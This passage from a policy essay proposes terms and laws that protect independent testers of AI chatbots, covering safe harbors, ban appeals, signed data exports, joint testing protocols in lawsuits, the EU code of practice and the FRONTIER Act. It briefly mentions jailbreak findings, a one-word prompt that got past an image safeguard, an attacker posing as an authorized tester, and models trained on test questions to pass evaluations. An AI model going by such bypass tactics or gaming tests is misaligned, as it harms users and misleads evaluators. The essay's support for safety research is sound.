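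The act's protection for AI testers has several gaps. It protects what people communicate, not the testing they did to learn it, so OpenAI could argue that the act doesn't affect its ban on unsolicited testing. It protects individuals and may not cover a university or newspaper that signed the contract itself. It applies to contracts used in selling or leasing goods or services, so it is less clear whether it covers free accounts. Companies can also still protect trade secrets and sue over defamatory statements.

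A California law in force since 2015 also forbids sellers from penalizing consumers for what they say about a product. If OpenAI or Anthropic banned a subscriber over a critical article, she could argue that the ban was a penalty. The company would presumably answer that it banned her for the jailbreaks described in the article.

A company can close these gaps in its own terms:

> Publishing findings about our services, favorable or not, never breaches this agreement, and we will not restrict your account because of it. If a method would let others cause serious harm, report it to us and withhold the method for up to 30 business days. You may publish at any time that the failure exists and how often it occurs.

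This wording treats a finding differently from the method behind it. Reporting that "the safeguard failed in 12 of 400 conversations" helps an attacker very little, but the prompt that defeated the safeguard may be all he needs. In a case like Southen's, where the prompt was the single word "screencap", reporting the finding reveals the method. He could still have published immediately, because the delay is for serious harms and a copied film frame is not one.

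### The legal claims a company gives up

Standard safe-harbor text already supplies most of what a company needs in order to waive its legal claims, but the company should not be the judge of its critic's good faith. A stronger version would read:

> We will not sue you, or support a prosecution, over testing that meets these conditions, even if another of our terms forbids it. If you and we disagree about whether you met them, a court or an independent arbitrator will decide. Later changes to our terms do not affect tests you have already done.

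The last sentence addresses a problem that Davidson and colleagues identify. Companies revise their terms at irregular intervals, and researchers may not notice a change that affects their work. A six-month study of ChatGPT and Claude that began in July 2026 would have been subject to new policies from both companies in November. The researcher should not have to worry that a company will judge tests she ran in July by rules introduced in November.

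Anthropic would also need to change its consumer terms. Users currently agree not to oppose an injunction over prohibited uses, and a waiver in the usage policy would protect researchers less if that agreement still applied to their work.

Someone who sends the phishing emails could not rely on this clause to claim that the company had authorized him, because the permission is conditional and he has not met the conditions. The company also gives up little under the CFAA, because an attacker who uses his own account is hard to prosecute for unauthorized access even without the clause. Fraud, extortion and theft remain crimes whether or not the company authorized his access to the chatbot.

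### Bans, reasons and appeals

Longpre and colleagues' sample text for a technical safe harbor includes a promise not to restrict studies merely because they could hurt the company. This is a good principle but hard to enforce, since a company that restricts a study to protect itself will rarely admit it. A banned researcher therefore needs to know what the company thinks she did and be able to contest it before someone other than the company.

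OpenAI already gives some customers a warning. According to OpenAI's page on safety checks, an organization whose requests repeatedly trigger the GPT-5 classifiers gets an email, and usually has seven days before it loses access. An individual researcher could benefit from the same delay, but a fixed waiting period would be dangerous in other cases. The dating-app studio that Anthropic banned had chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, so a week's notice could have let it deceive thousands more. The rule therefore needs an exception:

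> Before we restrict your account, we will tell you which rule we think you broke and which activity led us to think so. If waiting could harm someone, we may act first and tell you within two days. You can appeal to an employee who took no part in the decision, and then to an outside reviewer.

Companies worry that giving detailed reasons for a suspension will teach attackers how to avoid detection. They can reduce this risk by identifying the conversation and the rule without explaining what triggered the classifier. A researcher who reads "We suspended you over your conversation of March 3, under the rule on malware" knows what to explain. A sophisticated attacker might still learn something from that notice, but much less than from a description of the classifier.

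The European Union has already tested this arrangement on social media. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that suspends a user for breaking its terms must give specific reasons, and the user can take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The platform must deal with the body in good faith but does not have to accept its decision, which is a serious weakness. These rules do not clearly cover private conversations with a chatbot, though a company could adopt them voluntarily.

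The cost of outside review depends on how many appeals the company sends out. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025. If each outside review cost $300, reviewing them all would cost $15.6 million. If the company sent out only appeals from people who said they were testing the product, reporting on it or preparing a lawsuit, and these were 1% of the total, the cost would fall to $156,000. Spammers would soon learn to make the same claim, so the reviewer should first ask for something a real tester would have, such as notes, a list of prompts or a draft article. A university affiliation should help but not be required, or freelancers like Southen would lose their appeals before anyone looked at their work.

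Companies also need an internal rule about who may ban a critic. Safety staff should make the decision and write down the harm they want to prevent. Legal and press staff should not be able to request, recommend or approve the ban, and the company should record any attempt they make to influence it. Lawyers would still have to advise on legal duties, such as reporting child abuse or preserving evidence for a court.

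This separation would not remove every conflict of interest, because safety staff also read the news and may own shares in the company. But it would create evidence about whether the company would have banned someone with flattering results, which outsiders usually can't tell. If the file shows that safety staff identified a dangerous method before anyone in the press office had heard of the researcher, the company has a good answer to a charge of retaliation.

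### Records after a suspension

Anthropic lets people banned from its consumer plans export their data but may also delete it. A better clause would fix a period and list the contents:

> If we suspend or close your account, you will have 90 days to download your conversations, with the dates, model versions and settings. We will sign the file so others can check that nobody has altered it.

To sign a file, the company attaches a code that only it could have produced and that stops matching the file if anyone changes a word. Critics often have only screenshots, which are easy to fake, and nobody outside OpenAI can check most of the complaints about its cyber-abuse bans. With a signed file, a journalist could confirm that a conversation took place before writing about it, and a company could expose an invented one.

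Some files would contain material the company should not hand back, such as working instructions for a weapon. The company could remove those passages and keep a sealed copy for a court or an outside reviewer. It could also give the user a fingerprint of the removed text, a short code calculated from it, so that the company couldn't later substitute milder text.

Privacy also limits the export. An employee may share a workspace with colleagues who had nothing to do with the test, so she should get her own conversations but not their files. Ninety days is long enough for a banned user to make a copy, so the company would not have to keep everyone's data forever.

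### A protocol for tests in lawsuits

Some AI companies have written terms that work directly against litigants. Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta's license for its Llama 2 model ended if a user relied on the model's output in an intellectual property lawsuit. Such a term does nothing to make the model safer. A company that wanted to be fair to people suing it could write this instead:

> Testing our services for a legal claim is permitted research. We will not argue that a court should reject or discount evidence because the person who collected it broke our terms. On request, we will agree to a joint testing protocol.

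The protocol would settle in advance the questions that the New York Times and OpenAI have disputed since 2023. In a case about copied articles, the two sides might agree on the following points.

| Question | What the protocol could provide |
|---|---|
| Which model? | The version that customers used at the relevant time, which the company keeps available |
| Which settings? | Those that ordinary users have, with a separate run without filters to measure what the model memorized |
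| Which articles? | A random sample, plus any that either side chooses, with the results reported separately |
| How many attempts? | A fixed number for each article |
| Who sees the results? | Both sides see every output, including the failures |

The number of articles tested limits how precise the result can be. If an expert tests 700 randomly chosen articles and gets no copies, the model could still copy as many as about 0.4% of all articles under the same conditions, at the usual 95% confidence level. In an archive of 10 million articles, that would be about 43,000. Each side could honestly claim that this result supports its case, so it is better to decide before the test how much precision the case requires.

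Lawyers would keep their own experiments private, as the judge in *Tremblay* allowed, and share only the results of a joint test. They would design that test knowing that the other side would see everything. A joint test also avoids some of the privacy problem that arose over ChatGPT's logs, because it doesn't need any customer's conversations. But it can't show how often ordinary customers see copied text, so a court might still need a sample of real chats.

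The company gives up something here, since it can no longer accuse the other side of hacking for breaching its terms. But it can still argue that a test was unrepresentative, that an expert made mistakes, or that someone fabricated a transcript. In a case like the Raines', it can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what a user did, or that something else caused the harm. Those defenses don't depend on the usage policy, and a company with a strong case should prefer them.

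### Counting the researchers among the banned

Anthropic's published totals for bans and appeals combine spammers with everyone else, so researchers would learn little from a general promise to report "enforcement statistics". The company should commit to publishing, every six months, how many banned users said they were researchers, journalists or litigants, which rules it cited against them, how long their appeals took and how many appeals succeeded. It should also disclose how many legal threats it sent to such people.

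A random check of all bans can't replace these figures. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If 1,000 of them belonged to researchers, a random sample of 1,000 bans would have only about an 8% chance of including one. An auditor could apparently find nearly every sampled ban correct even if the company was banning every researcher it came across. The auditor should draw a separate sample from bans under the rules that testers are most likely to break, such as those on guardrails and malware.

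Companies can't always tell who is a researcher, and some people will falsely claim to be one. The figures should therefore show both how many people made the claim and how many of those claims the reviewer accepted. Very small numbers could identify someone, so a company that banned one journalist in Malta could report the case under "Europe". These counts would still miss everyone who decided not to start a test.

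### How the new rules would treat four users

Suppose a researcher poses as a depressed 15-year-old in 400 conversations with ChatGPT and finds that the safeguards fail in 12 of them, or 3%. OpenAI's current policy probably prohibits this as unsolicited safety testing. Under the redrafted policy, she has broken no rule, and she can publish her results the same day because a failure rate isn't a dangerous method. OpenAI's software might still suspend her account halfway through the study. She would then learn which conversations led to the suspension, send the reviewer her study plan, and use her signed records to publish the results she had so far.

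An attacker who wants phishing emails might begin every prompt by saying that he is an authorized tester. This would not loosen any safeguard, because the new rules only protect testers from punishment. If he sends the emails, he breaks the rules whatever he claimed. Before he sends them, the company may be unable to tell his account from the researcher's. It can suspend the account temporarily and ask for an explanation. He may invent a good one, so the new rules would let some attackers keep their accounts longer than they do now, but the company could keep watching the account and pass evidence of fraud to the police.

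A competitor could also call its work research. Suppose a rival company sends Claude 200,000 questions, publishes a comparison in which its own model wins, and then trains that model on Claude's answers. The comparison is legitimate even though its purpose is commercial, just as a database company should be able to publish a benchmark of Oracle's product. The training breaks the separate rule against copying the model, which the research exception leaves in place. Researchers often publish transcripts so that others can check their work, and a rival could train on those too. A researcher who includes a notice forbidding such training should not be responsible under this rule if someone ignores it.

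The plaintiff's lawyers may not want the company to know what their expert has found before they sue. The new rules let her test without an invitation and don't require her to report ordinary failures. If she finds a method that could cause serious harm, she has to disclose it to the company, but the lawyers could do this without revealing the rest of their case. They could also file the details under seal, so that the judge can read them but the public can't. The company could then challenge her sampling or conclusions, but not her right to have used the product.

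### What Europe already asks of AI companies

Companies would have to adopt all of these clauses voluntarily, and they have less reason to do so the more they have to hide. The European Union has taken steps toward requiring similar protections. Its AI Act imposes duties on the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice published on July 10, 2025 gives them one way to comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it.

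The code's safety chapter, reproduced in English in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. Companies must also give them access to the models' chains of thought, where available, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI threatened to cut off ordinary users who asked about its models' chains of thought.

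The code forbids "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. That covers both lawsuits and bans, which makes it the closest thing to an official technical safe harbor. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
- They do not deliberately misuse confidential user data.
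- They do not use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

The company can't use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would increase the danger. Anthropic's public bounty policy sets no deadline, so it would not meet this standard if Anthropic applied it to the code's evaluators.

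Companies also may not train their models on the evaluators' prompts or the resulting outputs without permission, because a model trained on the test questions could pass the next test without being any safer.

The main limitation is that the ban on retaliation appears to protect only evaluators the company selects, using criteria it publishes, from those who apply. Someone like Southen, who opened an account without asking anyone, would not be protected. The code also concerns "systemic" risks, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Companies can consider others, including risks to public mental health, but a study of copied film frames would almost certainly fall outside the code. A company also doesn't have to give evaluators this access for a model it considers as safe as one it has already assessed.

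### The American bills

The main federal proposal of 2026 focuses on auditors hired by the companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers of advanced models to undergo annual third-party audits. The largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an organization licensed by the Commerce Department to assess their safety measures continuously.

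| | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company | Evaluators whom the company selects under published criteria | Auditors whom the company hires, some of them licensed |
| What they can see | Models, chains of thought and versions with fewer safeguards | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work |
| Who publishes | The evaluators | The company, which may redact the reports |
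| Protection for the examiner | No retaliation for testing or publishing | Immunity from most claims over catastrophic losses |

The bill contains some good safeguards against auditors who favor the developer. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make an annual auditor's fee depend on the result. If a developer limits what a licensed organization can examine, the organization must describe the limit in its report. Officials can also challenge excessive redactions. Companies could adopt all of these safeguards now for their own research programs.

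But the immunity would protect a licensed organization from victims of a disaster it failed to prevent, not a critic from the developer. The bill's rules on audits and licensed assessments contain no safe harbor for people who test a product uninvited. They also concern catastrophes, defined as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so auditors would have no duty to examine the failures the Raines allege. Members of the public could confidentially report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but the department would not have to review them.

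Other bills also emphasize official or hired examiners. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent audits. In July, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of the most advanced models before release and update how the government discloses AI-related vulnerabilities. Better disclosure procedures could help someone who finds a security flaw, but they would not necessarily stop a company from banning her.

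*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed that Congress protect good-faith research on generative AI through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill originally meant to give researchers access to social media data. This is closer to what uninvited testers need.

Congress could start with a smaller change by extending the Consumer Review Fairness Act to protect product testing as well as reviews. Standard contracts could then no longer bar customers from testing, in good faith, a product they are entitled to use, or from publishing the results. Companies could still forbid theft, fraud and dangerous disclosures, and the government would not have to license anyone or decide who counts as a researcher.

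Forbidding retaliatory bans would protect testers more but would be harder to enact and enforce. A company could argue that the government has no right to make it keep serving a particular customer, and the company could usually cite some other violation as the reason for the ban. A law could address the second problem by requiring the company to give its reasons when it bans a user, and to prove them if the user shows that the ban came soon after critical findings. Courts already use a similar approach when an employee says her employer fired her for reporting wrongdoing.

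States could act first, although the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to limit what states can do. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, in place of a "patchwork" of state rules. A state law that voided bans on testing might survive the Act because it would concern consumer contracts, but companies would probably challenge it.

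LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House committees to which it was referred on July 23, 2026, the day its sponsors introduced it. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If the sponsors have to reintroduce it, they could add a clause for testers whom no company has hired.
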